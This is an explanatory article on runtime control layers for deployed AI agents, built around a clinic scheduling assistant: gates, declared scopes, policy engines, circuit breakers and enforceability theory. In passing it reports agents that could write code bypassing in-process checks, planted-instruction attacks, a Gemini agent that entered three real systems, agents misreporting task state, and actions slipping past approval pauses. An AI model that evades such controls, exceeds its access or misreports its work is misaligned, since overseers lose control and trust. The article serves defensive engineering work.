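# Runtime control layers for deployed AI: circuit breakers, attestation and smart contracts that stop out-of-scope outputs

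## What a deployment-time control layer is

A deployment-time control layer is software that sits between a deployed AI system and whatever the system can affect, such as the people who read its answers, the accounts it can draw on and the records it can change. The layer compares each output with a written statement of what the system may do, and stops, replaces or holds back any output that the statement doesn't allow. Researchers also use the terms "runtime guardrails" and "runtime governance" to mean much the same thing.

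The need for such software grew as language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in training, were put to more uses. A language model only produces text, so to book a slot or send a payment it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that ordinary software outside the model carries out. A check between the request and its execution can prevent the effect. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act through physical machines, places its governance layer at this point. The layer's duties include evaluating policies, interrupting execution when an anomaly occurs, dispatching a rollback, handling human approval and keeping an audit log.

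### The parts of the layer

A deployed system's declared scope is a statement of what it may say, do and spend, written in enough detail for software to apply. For example, a clinic's scheduling assistant, built on a language model, might be allowed to answer questions about appointments, book slots and refund fees from a prepaid wallet, up to 50 euros per refund and 500 euros per day. Anything else is out of scope, whether or not it is harmful.

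A monitor checks outputs against the declared scope. For refunds, the monitor can be a policy engine, a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether a tool call may run. For conversation, it is often a second model that scores the text. A monitor alone can only report, so stopping an output requires a gate, the point where the output waits until the check allows or blocks it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate as a function with three inputs: the effects already carried out, the proposed action and the monitor's scores. The gate returns "allow", "block" or a substitute action before an irreversible action commits.

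The inputs must include the record of earlier effects because some rules concern totals or sequences. Fifteen refunds of 35 euros are each within the clinic's limit per refund, but the fifteenth brings the day's total to 525 euros. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a database read followed by an email to an outside address. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may send confidential data outside the company.

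The gate's position matters as much as its rules. Kaptein and colleagues point out that many agents run their checks inside their own process, and that an agent able to write code could in principle write code that bypasses them. At the clinic, then, only the gate should hold the key to the wallet, because an assistant with any other access to the wallet could avoid the limits. Security engineers call the condition that every consequential output passes through the gate "complete mediation". It is one of five premises that together imply that no out-of-scope effect can occur.

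When an output fails the check, the layer can block it, ask a person, substitute a safe answer or halt the system. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of Coralogix, says in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that requiring human approval for every action in production leaves agents nearly useless during incidents. He would let read-only queries run, hold some writes for approval and block destructive commands. Assaraf is describing his own company's approach, so his claim warrants some caution, but the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) likewise reports that stricter runtime rules lower the risk of catastrophe but may also block unusual but harmless requests.

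### One refund and one question about a dose

A patient who cancelled her appointment in good time asks for her 35-euro fee back. The assistant has already refunded 410 euros that day.

1. The model reads her message and writes a tool call for a refund of 35 euros against her booking.
2. The gate holds the call. No money has left the wallet.
3. The policy engine fetches the facts from the clinic's own records and ignores what the conversation claims about them. The booking exists, she paid 35 euros for it, she cancelled before the deadline, and nobody has refunded it yet.
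4. The policy engine tests both limits: 35 is below 50, and 410 plus 35 makes 445, which is below 500.
5. The gate releases the call, the wallet pays, and the day's total rises to 445 euros.
6. The layer logs the request, the facts, the version of the rules and the verdict. The assistant's message confirming the refund is an output too, and it passes through the gate as text.

If the total had been 480 euros, the sum would have been 515, and the gate would have blocked the call or sent it to the receptionist.

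The third step can also go wrong when the records system does not answer. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) stresses the difference between a lookup that found nothing and a lookup that failed. A failed search for earlier refunds does not show that there were none. In such a case, Song would have the agent abstain and name the missing evidence, or escalate to an accountable person. If the request itself is ambiguous, the agent should clarify it with whoever made it. The check itself can also be down. In Song's constructed example, an agent approves product reviews, and a review stays pending while the policy service is unavailable. Such a system fails closed, meaning that it blocks everything when the check breaks. A system that fails open lets everything through, which keeps the service running but unprotected. For refunds, the clinic would surely want to fail closed, since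 a patient can wait a day for a 35-euro refund.

Later the same patient asks how much of a painkiller her six-year-old may take, and the model drafts a reply with a figure in milligrams. There is no tool call to check and no limit to compare the figure with, so the gate holds the draft while the monitor judges whether the text keeps to appointments. The monitor classes it as medical advice, and the gate instead sends a prepared answer saying that the assistant handles only appointments and giving the telephone number of the clinic's nurse. The draft may have been correct, but it was out of scope because the clinic never declared that its assistant may advise on medicines.

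The refund check needs only arithmetic on trusted records, while the dose check requires a judgement about meaning. Ray's example of an assistant with access to email and payments includes both kinds of check. A cap on daily transfers to any one recipient needs only a counter and a trustworthy clock. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved addresses depends on whether a text contains personal data, which only a fallible judge can decide. Ray describes such a judge by its miss rate, the share of violations it lets through, and its false alarm rate, the share of compliant outputs it flags. At the clinic, a miss sends a dose to a parent. A false alarm turns away a patient who asks whether she may eat before her blood test, because her question about an appointment looks like one about health.

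### Training, testing and the off switch

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and operators add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Both change what the model is likely to write, but neither can stop an output from taking effect. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a prompt telling a model never to email customer data without approval makes a breach less likely, but nothing stops the model if it ignores the instruction, misreads it or is manipulated by other text. The same applies to trained refusals, which also only make a breach less likely. Assaraf gives the example of a cybersecurity test of Google's Gemini in which, by his account, a configuration error gave the agent internet access and it entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. Network isolation or a list of permitted targets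 would have blocked that access regardless of how the model assessed its situation.

Trained refusals also aren't tailored to each customer. A company that sells a general-purpose model trains it to refuse what would be harmful for almost any customer. It has no reason to make the model refuse every question about painkillers, even though the clinic has reason to want this.

Training is still useful. Suppose a well-trained model drafts dose advice for one such question in twenty, and the monitor misses one such draft in ten. Then one question in two hundred ends with a dose on the patient's screen. This assumes that the drafts training fails to prevent are no harder for the monitor to catch than other dose advice, which may well be false.

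Testing before release covers a finite set of inputs, but patients can type anything, and a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. The system also changes after testing, and Song lists the usual causes as a provider retiring a model version, somebody revising a policy, or an upstream database changing its format. An overall score can hide a resulting regression. In Song's hypothetical example, a release raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule. An operator would reject that release, though it would pass if judged by a composite score. A runtime check covers the outputs that actually occur, including those no tester thought of.

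Some rules still belong in design or in later review. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) proposes enforcing a rule at runtime only if it meets four conditions: the event is observable before it happens, the rule is definite enough to decide, the intervention is tolerable in operation, and review afterwards would come too late. The clinic's refund limit meets all four, but a duty to serve speakers of every language equally well does not, because no single reply shows a breach.

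A manual off switch depends on a person noticing the problem, and a payment can go through before anyone does. The switch also stops everything, including permitted bookings, whereas a gate can refuse one refund and still let the next patient reschedule. Operators still want the switch for situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

### Runtime verification and design by contract

The monitor comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks a program while it runs. Older methods try to prove that every possible run of a program satisfies a property. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes checking only the current run. It defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite record of events and gives a verdict, and it calls for at least three possible verdicts (true, false and inconclusive). The rule "No refund above 50 euros"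 becomes false as soon as a larger refund is issued. Until then, the verdict stays inconclusive while the system runs, because a later refund may still break the rule. Such monitors can also be left in the finished product, which Leucker and Schallhart describe as "testing forever".

Runtime verification by itself detects violations but does not intervene. Methods for intervening developed separately, in computer security. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. *More Enforceable Security Policies* then compared monitors by how they can respond to a violation. The simplest terminate the program, while more powerful ones can suppress individual actions or insert new ones. The halting, blocking and substituting used in control layers recognisably derive from these responses.

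The declared scope owes more to design by contract, which the software engineer Bertrand Meyer developed for the programming language Eiffel. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) explains the method with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. In software, a precondition states what the caller of a routine must ensure, and a postcondition states what the routine guarantees in return. A failed precondition means a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition means a bug in the routine. A control layer is full of checks, but Meyer concluded that programmers should stop adding redundant ones, because a clear contract assigns each condition to one party and lets the other rely on it.

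A language model disrupts this division of labour because no code fixes its behaviour, so nobody can rely on it to do its part. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that the postcondition of a model call holds only where the surrounding program checks it. They rank constraints by what can break them. At the clinic, a prompt asking the model to keep refunds below 50 euros is the weakest kind, since it fails whenever the model errs. A policy engine that rejects larger refunds fails only if it has a bug. The strongest constraint is a missing capability, because an assistant without a tool for issuing prescriptions cannot issue one.

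Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. AI agents derived the constraints each place should enforce from a description of its function, without access to the code, and human reviewers checked the results. At 82% of the places, the program had some check both before and after the call, but 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of the places met all of theirs. The 5.3% figure is strict because a place fails if it misses even one constraint, and it depends on the researchers' judgment of what each place needed. The runtime tests are harder to dispute. The researchers tried 60 suspected ways to cause harm through the gaps, and 38 worked. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38.

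Later contracts for agents also cover timing and the agent's surroundings. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) pairs a guarantee by the agent, such as issuing refunds only within the authorised limit, with an assumption about its surroundings, such as a policy service that supplies valid authorisations. An obligation the agent has not yet met stays open, because a later action can still meet it.

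### Circuit breakers, attestation and smart contracts

A gate decides about one output at a time. Three further devices settle questions that a single verdict leaves open.

A circuit breaker suspends the system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It also sets the conditions for resuming. Suppose the clinic's assistant normally issues two or three refunds an hour and suddenly issues ten in five minutes. Each refund may be within the limits, but the sudden increase suggests that someone has found a way to trick the assistant. A breaker on the refund rate would suspend payments until a person has checked them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind proposal that combines all three devices, would use breakers to slow or halt whole markets of interacting agents.

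An attestation shows outsiders which check ran. The clinic's insurer cannot see into the clinic's server, and a log that the clinic could edit proves little. An attestation relies on hashes and a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key computes from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the key's holder signed that exact message. An attestation is a signed statement that might, for example, record that a program checked a given refund against a scope, and identify both the program and the scope by their hashes. The insurer can compare these hashes with those of the versions it approved. The attestation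 does not show how well the approved program detects medical advice.

A smart contract is a program that sets who can change the rule and what happens after a breach. It runs on a shared ledger, a record that many parties keep in identical copies and extend by agreed rules, so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. The program executes its rules without further consent from any party. If it controls the clinic's wallet, a manager cannot raise the daily limit unless the program allows it. The program can also hold a deposit from the company that supplied the assistant and pay it to the clinic after a proven breach.

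Leucker and Schallhart had already considered contracts with penalties. They follow a definition in which a contract sets out obligations and the penalties for violating them, and a party that violates an obligation but pays the penalty has not broken the contract. Under that definition, a supplier whose assistant gives a parent the wrong dose would not break the contract if it forfeited its deposit, even though the parent would still have the wrong dose.

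## Declaring a model's scope

A declared scope specifies which of a system's possible outputs the operator permits. Formally, if h is the record of what has happened so far, the scope is a set S(h) of outputs. An output is in scope if it belongs to that set, regardless of whether it is true, useful or harmless. The argument that no out-of-scope effect can occur depends on complete mediation, but it also requires the declared scope to determine whether each possible output is permitted. "Be helpful about appointments" does not meet this requirement, because two careful readers would disagree about which replies it permits.

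### Five ways to bound an output

A clinic cannot list every permitted reply, so it describes the set through limits. For the scheduling assistant, they might look like this:

| Bound | In plain words | As a short rule |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The assistant discusses only appointments and their fees. | topic(reply) is "appointments" or "fees" |
| Format | Replies have at most 120 words, and tool calls follow the fixed format. | words(reply) ≤ 120; call matches format |
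| Actions and their parameters | The assistant may look up bookings, book slots and refund up to 50 euros at a time. | tool is look_up, book or refund; refund amount ≤ 50 |
| Resource budget | Refunds come to at most 500 euros a day. | refunded today + amount ≤ 500 |
| Earlier events | The assistant refunds a booking only if the patient paid for it and cancelled in time, and only once. | refund(b) needs paid(b), cancelled_in_time(b) and not refunded(b) |

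An output must pass every limit that applies to it. A refund call has no topic, so the topic rule does not apply, but the other four do. The topic rule is as short as the others, but applying it requires a judgement about meaning.

Extra wording can make that judgement easier. *4D-ARE* (2026), a method for writing down what an agent should do, puts the rules in a specification file and adds a separate layer for what the agent must not do, such as reasoning about domains outside its specification. Prohibitions help when it is unclear whether a request falls within a permitted topic, even though they are logically redundant if the scope already lists everything permitted. The clinic could write that the assistant never advises on medicines, even before an appointment, and that it may repeat the fasting instructions attached to a booking. The rule on fasting instructions would cover the patient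 who asks whether she may eat before her blood test.

Checking the last two rows of the table requires a record of earlier calls. Each of eleven 50-euro refunds obeys the single-refund limit, but together they break the daily limit, as with the fifteen 35-euro refunds described earlier. The eleventh call has the same tool, amount and format as the first, so only the running total shows that the limit has been broken.

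That total also has to cover every assistant that spends from the wallet. If the clinic runs a second assistant for telephone calls, each could refund 300 euros and stay within the 500 limit by its own count, but together they would refund 600. Kaptein and colleagues account for this by defining a policy as a function of the agent, its path so far, the proposed step and a shared state that the policy engine keeps across all agents. The function returns the probability that the step would violate the policy. They want it to be deterministic, always giving the same result for the same inputs, because otherwise nobody could verify an audit log.

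Some permitted values are unknown until the agent has read the relevant data. *Sapien* (2026) proposes a policy language with a memory and gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent her money last week. A plain list of permitted tools must allow the agent to list transactions and send money, so it also allows a payment of any size to anyone. Fixed limits on the recipient and the amount do not solve the problem, because the agent learns both only from the transactions, so the rule has to refer to what the agent found there.

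### The Runtime Assurance Contract

A scope can also depend on the state of the evidence and on whether anyone is free to review a decision. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proposed the Runtime Assurance Contract to combine these conditions. It is a six-component specification that an operator could implement, and Zabolotnii says it is "not a deployed enforcement engine".

The first is the autonomy boundary, which assigns each proposed action one of three verdicts: allow, require review or deny. The verdict depends on the context and the version of the policy in force. At the clinic, a 35-euro refund might get "allow", an 80-euro refund "require review" and a prescription "deny". The second component, eligibility, determines whether a particular model or tool may perform a task given the current evidence. The layer rechecks eligibility before each execution and after a retry,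 a switch of component or a change of policy.

The third component is a transition policy that chooses whether to execute a component, verify evidence, retry, switch to another component, escalate to a person, defer in a safe state, act or stop. "Execute" means running a component to produce a result, and "act" means releasing that result into the world. The fourth component, human authority, specifies who is accountable, who owns the fallback, what credentials the reviewer needs and how soon the reviewer must answer. It also includes measures of capacity, such as queue length, because a named reviewer who has no time to review does not meet the requirement.

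The fifth component is a record of every transition, with its time, source, reason, the versions involved and any review. The sixth is a set of mandatory conditions, which Zabolotnii calls hard gates. Each returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or a third value for "unknown". The rule for releasing an action is then

Permit = [next step is "act"] ∧ [every applicable condition returns 1].

A single failure or unknown therefore blocks the action, even if everything else scores well. Zabolotnii adds that no learned component may authorise a consequential action or alter its own boundary. Low confidence may reduce an agent's autonomy, but the agent must pass every check however confident it is. A missing record counts as a failure of the operation, and a review that misses its deadline leads to deferral or a stop, never to automatic approval.

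In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. The condition that requires fresh context fails, so the transition policy triggers a retry and the agent fetches a current list. The order still does not go out, because another condition requires a credentialed clinician who can respond within the set limits. The next step is therefore "escalate", not "act". Checking each tool call separately could have passed all of them.

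The requirement for separate conditions is a response to systems that add up weighted risk scores and refuse only when the total reaches a threshold. In one vendor's introductory example, the threshold is 0.6 and requests for login credentials have a weight of 0.45. A message that is 85% likely to be such a request therefore adds only about 0.38 to the total, and it passes if nothing else looks wrong. Zabolotnii tested both approaches on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. The vendor's settings let through 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked, while the separate conditions let through none.

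The comparison slightly overstates the contract's advantage, because a weighted sum with better settings did equally well. Zabolotnii proved that when signals are either on or off and each sometimes fires alone, the two approaches agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. At that setting, any one alarm is enough to refuse. In a second set of cases, written by another company's model that had not seen the checks, the contract's conditions let through 16 of the 62 faulty changes that the detectors were supposed to catch. Those 16 set off no alarm, so changing how alarms are combined would not have caught them. All these cases were synthetic and came from coding, so whether the contract would improve decisions at a real clinic remains unknown.

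### Out of scope, harmful, false and unfamiliar

Suppose a patient's son types an algebra problem into the clinic's chat, and the model answers it correctly. The answer is harmless, and a general-purpose model has surely seen thousands like it in training, but the gate should block it because it is out of scope. An operator who thinks this is too strict can add algebra to the scope. That decision belongs to the operator, because a monitor that allows whatever seems harmless is enforcing a different rule from the one the operator wrote.

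The same reasoning applies to medical advice, where the stakes are higher. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) considers an assistant in a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. Zhou argues that if a user asks it for a diagnosis or a choice of treatment, it should refuse or redirect the question, because even a technically correct answer could breach regulatory boundaries, professional norms or the institution's policies. Zhou puts factual errors, meaning outputs that contradict authoritative sources or leave out critical facts, in a separate category.

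An output can also be within scope and false. If the scheduling assistant tells a patient that her appointment is at ten when it is at eleven, the reply passes every limit in the table. The clinic can catch this error by adding a rule that any appointment time in a reply must match the booking record. Scope rules can check some facts in this way, provided that the clinic has a trusted record of the answer.

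Unfamiliarity is a reasonable basis for detecting out-of-scope requests, because software can measure it, but it is a poor definition of scope. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats the problem as out-of-distribution detection. The agent's scope induces a distribution of requests, and the system rejects or reroutes any request that does not appear to come from it. For an agent that handles patients' appointments, a request in Frisian to move an appointment is unusual but in scope. A question about how many painkillers to take before Tuesday's appointment is out of scope, yet it closely resembles questions about what to bring. The model's training data probably includes a great deal about painkillers, so checking whether a request is unlike that data would be an even worse test.

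Good results do not bring an output into scope either. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents that look for security holes in computer systems, where the client's permission covers only some machines. If an agent finds a real hole on a machine outside the permission, the finding does not count, and the agent may have committed a crime. The benchmark has 30 tasks that an agent cannot complete without crossing the boundary, so an agent that respects the scope always fails them. An agent can also cross the boundary and still fail, so a judge has to read the full record of tool calls to tell whether it stayed in scope.

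Harm can also occur entirely within scope. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that share resources and know which ones are theirs, but have technical permission to act on the others' as well. A runtime authorisation layer blocked the agents from acting on each other's resources, and when the task was winnable it prevented most of the harm. An agent could still put another at a disadvantage by misreporting the state of its own task, which a rule about whose resources an agent may touch does not cover.

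At the clinic, the worst case might be an emergency. A man writes that his chest hurts and his left arm is numb, and he asks for the first slot tomorrow. Offering him the slot follows every rule in the table. Telling him to call an ambulance breaks the topic rule, so the definition correctly classifies that advice as out of scope, even though it may save his life. The scope itself is wrong because the people who wrote it forgot to include a message for emergencies.

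### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a legal concept similar to the declared scope, called the "intended purpose". The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The clinic is a "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority.

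Intended purpose is therefore the supplier's description of what the assistant is for, while declared scope is the clinic's rule for which individual outputs are allowed. A single reply that includes a dose breaks the scope without changing the assistant's intended purpose. For the patient's side of the exchange, the Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Parents' questions to a clinic's assistant about painkillers seem highly foreseeable.

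Marketing also counts towards a system's intended purpose, but a gate compares outputs only with the rules in its file. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as "high-risk", which brings extra duties under the Act, if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. The draft calls for an unambiguous description of scope and intended use, which is close to what a policy engine needs. It is not binding, and the final version may differ.

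It is easy to write an unambiguous description of an assistant that only books slots. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, observes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. Operators face the same difficulty when writing a topic rule for an agent that handles many kinds of tasks.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, a deployer such as the clinic also takes on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and explain known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. This gives providers a reason to write explicit limits. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December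 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

### The gap between written and meant scope

The man with chest pain illustrates a general weakness of declared scopes. People who declare a scope write down the cases they think of, in a language that can express only some of what they mean, and the system then meets cases they did not think of. *Sapien* similarly states that how closely a policy can approximate the ideal depends on how expressive the policy language is. Its own language cannot express everything either, so it relies on AI judges for the rest, on a best-effort basis.

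This makes the conclusion that the five premises rule out effects outside the scope less useful, but it does not refute the argument, because the conclusion concerns only the written scope. A clinic could satisfy all five premises and still offer a man having a heart attack an appointment for the next morning.

The usual first remedy is default deny, under which the gate blocks anything the scope does not expressly permit. If a supplier's update gives the assistant a new tool for issuing prescriptions, the tool stays unusable until somebody adds it to the scope. Default deny works well against actions that nobody foresaw, but it does not narrow a permission that is too wide, so the gate would still allow the slot for the man with chest pain. It also adds wrongful refusals, and Zabolotnii warns that blocking by default can cause harm through delayed care, denied service or unequal access to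 scarce reviewers.

Operators often send doubtful cases to a person, who can apply the intent behind a scope declaration. A receptionist would know at once what to do about a patient's numb left arm. But the control layer has to flag a case as doubtful before it can escalate it, and offering the patient a free appointment looks like an ordinary output. Escalation also requires someone to be available. If nobody is there at three in the morning, the Runtime Assurance Contract would defer or stop, which is fine for a refund request but dangerous if the patient is having a heart attack.

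Reviewed templates reduce how much judgement is needed at runtime. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes locking down an agent's operating scope as a good fit for straightforward tasks, such as customer service portals that offer standardised answers. If the clinic's assistant could only choose among forty prepared replies, staff could read all forty before any patient did. One reply would tell the patient to call an ambulance, and the clinic could have the assistant send it at any mention of chest pain, even though some of those patients will only have pulled a muscle. The model can still choose the wrong reply, but it can no longer invent a dose. The agent is also far less general, so a patient with an unusual question about her booking will end up telephoning the clinic anyway.

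The people who write a model's scope can later add whatever they missed, provided that they keep track of versions. In Zabolotnii's contract, a reviewer's approval holds only for the exact versions of the context, rule, component, input and output that the reviewer saw. Suppose the receptionist approves an 80-euro refund, but the clinic forbids refunds above 60 euros before the wallet pays. The approval lapses, and the layer has to evaluate the refund again. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short scenarios to check such behaviour. The full model handled all 18 as specified, while a version that carried old approvals and verifications across changes failed five. The scenarios show only that the model follows its own specification, but an operator could easily overlook failures like these five.

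Revising the scope helps only the patients who arrive after someone has noticed a gap in it. This delay is tolerable for refunds, because the clinic can correct a wrong payment the next day, but not for emergencies. The clinic should therefore have clinical staff look for missing cases before the assistant answers its first patient.

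## What a runtime check can enforce

Writing down a scope does not enforce it. The argument that a control layer can enforce it has five premises:

1. Every consequential output passes through the gate.
2. The declared scope forbids what its authors meant to forbid.
3. The check judges each output correctly before the output takes effect.
4. Neither the model nor the operator can alter the check unnoticed.
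5. Stopping leaves a safe state, with nothing half-done that causes harm.

Therefore, no out-of-scope effect occurs.

To see why, suppose such an effect did occur at the clinic. Either an output or the layer's own intervention caused it. Any output had to pass through the gate, where an unaltered check would have judged it correctly and blocked it. The intervention could have caused the effect only if stopping was unsafe. So one of the premises must be false. The word "unnoticed" leaves a small gap, because someone who notices a change to the check must still act before the next output.

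The other four premises are enough to show that the written scope is protected, so this reasoning doesn't use the premise about what the scope's writers meant. But without that premise, the clinic might perfectly enforce a rule it never wanted.

### Facts and matters of degree

Whether an installation has complete mediation and whether its check has integrity are factual engineering questions. An engineer can investigate them by listing every route to the wallet and everyone who can edit the rules. Whether stopping is safe is also mostly a factual question, but engineers have to answer it separately for each kind of action.

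How well the scope matches its authors' intentions is a matter of degree. Whether the check judges correctly depends on the rule. The refund check can be right every time, but the dose check has a miss rate. Even a low miss rate adds up. If a share q of outputs breaks the rule, the check misses a share β of those, and the cases are independent, then Ray gives the probability of at least one miss in H outputs as

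1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

In the earlier example, one in two hundred painkiller questions ended with a dose on the screen, so qβ is 0.005. Over a hundred such questions, the probability that at least one parent sees a dose is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

A stricter check misses less but blocks more legitimate work. Ray tested a gate on an agent facing attacks that plant instructions in the data it reads. With the stricter of two judges, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but the gate blocked 78% of calls and the agent's task success fell from 25% to 18%. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it.

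### Complete mediation

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that this holds only if the agent cannot act without going through the check. Security engineers call a component that provides complete mediation a reference monitor, a concept from Anderson's 1972 work. A reference monitor must also resist tampering and be verifiable. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a rule in a prompt does not qualify because untrusted data in the same input can override it.

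The hard part is finding every way a system could take a forbidden action. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, even those buried deep in the system. At the clinic, a refund rule would have to cover the refund tool, the wallet's web page, voucher codes and anything else that moves money to a patient.

Engineers can place the gate low enough in the system that the different routes to an action all pass through it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system's core to open files or start other programs. It evaluates each call before the operating system executes it, so it can block a harmful action hidden inside an approved tool. Engineers can also secure the resource itself. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), every path that can change the infrastructure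 rejects any credentials except the broker's. The clinic does the same on a small scale when only the gate holds the key to the wallet.

Claims of complete mediation need testing. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls inside the operating system. Its first version claimed that there were 123 paths and that all were mediated. A rebuilt test found 59 synchronous paths from agent to system, 43 of them mediated, and the author withdrew the claim. Two groups of paths, including tool calls, were fully mediated, but six system calls still had no gate.

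Approval steps can also let actions through before a person decides. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Five of them can pause an agent until a person approves a sensitive action. In all five, another action requested in the same step went ahead during the pause. Suppose the clinic's assistant asks in one step to refund 80 euros and to cancel the appointment. The receptionist rejects the refund because the patient wants to keep her slot, but the assistant has already cancelled it. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with an approval request took effect before anyone had decided.

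It is less clear how often this happens in practice. On ten tasks Khan wrote, the older model GPT-4o combined a sensitive call with another call in 14% of runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the problem did not arise, although planted instructions could reliably trigger it. Khan's remedy, a separate gate outside the framework, blocked every violation in the tests, provided every action with an effect went through it.

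### Safety and liveness

Some rules are unenforceable even if every action passes through the gate. Schneider studied a monitor that follows a program's actions one at a time and can only allow the next action or halt the program. The monitor has access to a single run, so it can enforce only rules that each run obeys or breaks independently of other runs. It cannot allow a violation that a later action might repair, because it cannot predict whether the program will stop first. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

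Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. Formally, a rule P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

Here, σ[..i] means the first i steps of the run. "Never refund more than 500 euros in a day" is a safety property because once a refund brings the clinic's total for the day to 515 euros, no later step can undo the violation.

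"Every patient gets an answer" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. A patient who has waited an hour may still receive an answer, so the monitor never reaches a point where the rule is definitely broken. Halting the assistant would only ensure that she gets no answer from it. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver it.

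Adding a deadline makes the clinic's rule a safety property, because an eleven-minute wait definitely breaks "every patient gets an answer within ten minutes". A halting monitor still cannot enforce it, because stopping the assistant does not stop the clock. Schneider noticed this exception, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues built it into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). They separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A rule is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action that the monitor can prevent. The clinic could therefore enforce "no refund for ten minutes after a failed identity check", because the monitor can block the refund and only has to observe the failed check and the clock.

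Other rules concern more than one run. Suppose the clinic's assistant must never reveal whether somebody is a patient. The reply "I cannot find that booking" may or may not reveal this, depending on what the assistant would have written about somebody else, which the monitor has no record of. Schneider notes that monitors handle such a rule by enforcing a stricter one. For example, the clinic could send the same fixed reply to everyone who has not proved their identity, though some of those replies would be unhelpful.

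### A state machine for the refund limit

Schneider represented these monitors as security automata, which are state machines that read each action and reject any for which they have no transition. For the clinic's refund limits, the automaton needs to store only r, the euros refunded so far that day. In the diagram, a is the amount of the requested refund.

```
 start: r = 0
      |
      v
 +---------+   0 < a ≤ 50 and r + a = 500:     +-----------+
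 |  OPEN   |   pay a, set r to 500             | EXHAUSTED |
 | r < 500 | --------------------------------> |  r = 500  |
 |         | <-------------------------------- |           |
 +---------+   midnight: set r to 0            +-----------+

 OPEN -> OPEN   0 < a ≤ 50 and r + a < 500: pay a, add a to r
 OPEN -> OPEN   midnight: set r to 0
```

The gate blocks any refund without a matching transition and leaves r unchanged. The condition that a must be positive also matters, because a "refund" of minus 40 euros would otherwise make room for another 40. Starting from the 410 euros in the earlier example, an afternoon might go like this:

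| Event | Calculation | Result | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 35 | 410 + 35 = 445 | Pay | 445 |
| Refund of 50 | 445 + 50 = 495 | Pay | 495 |
| Refund of 20 | 495 + 20 = 515 | Block | 495 |
| Refund of 5 | 495 + 5 = 500 | Pay | 500 |
| Refund of 10 | 500 + 10 = 510 | Block | 500 |
| Midnight | – | Reset | 0 |
| Refund of 20 | 0 + 20 = 20 | Pay | 20 |

Schneider's monitor would have halted the assistant at the first 20-euro request, so the patient owed 5 euros would have had to wait for a restart. Blocking one action and letting the program try another is more convenient, but Schneider found that it does not let such a monitor enforce any more policies.

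The gate must check and update r, the total refunded so far, in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two 35-euro requests arrive together when r is 440, each could pass the check with a total of 475, and the clinic would have refunded 510 euros, which is over the limit.

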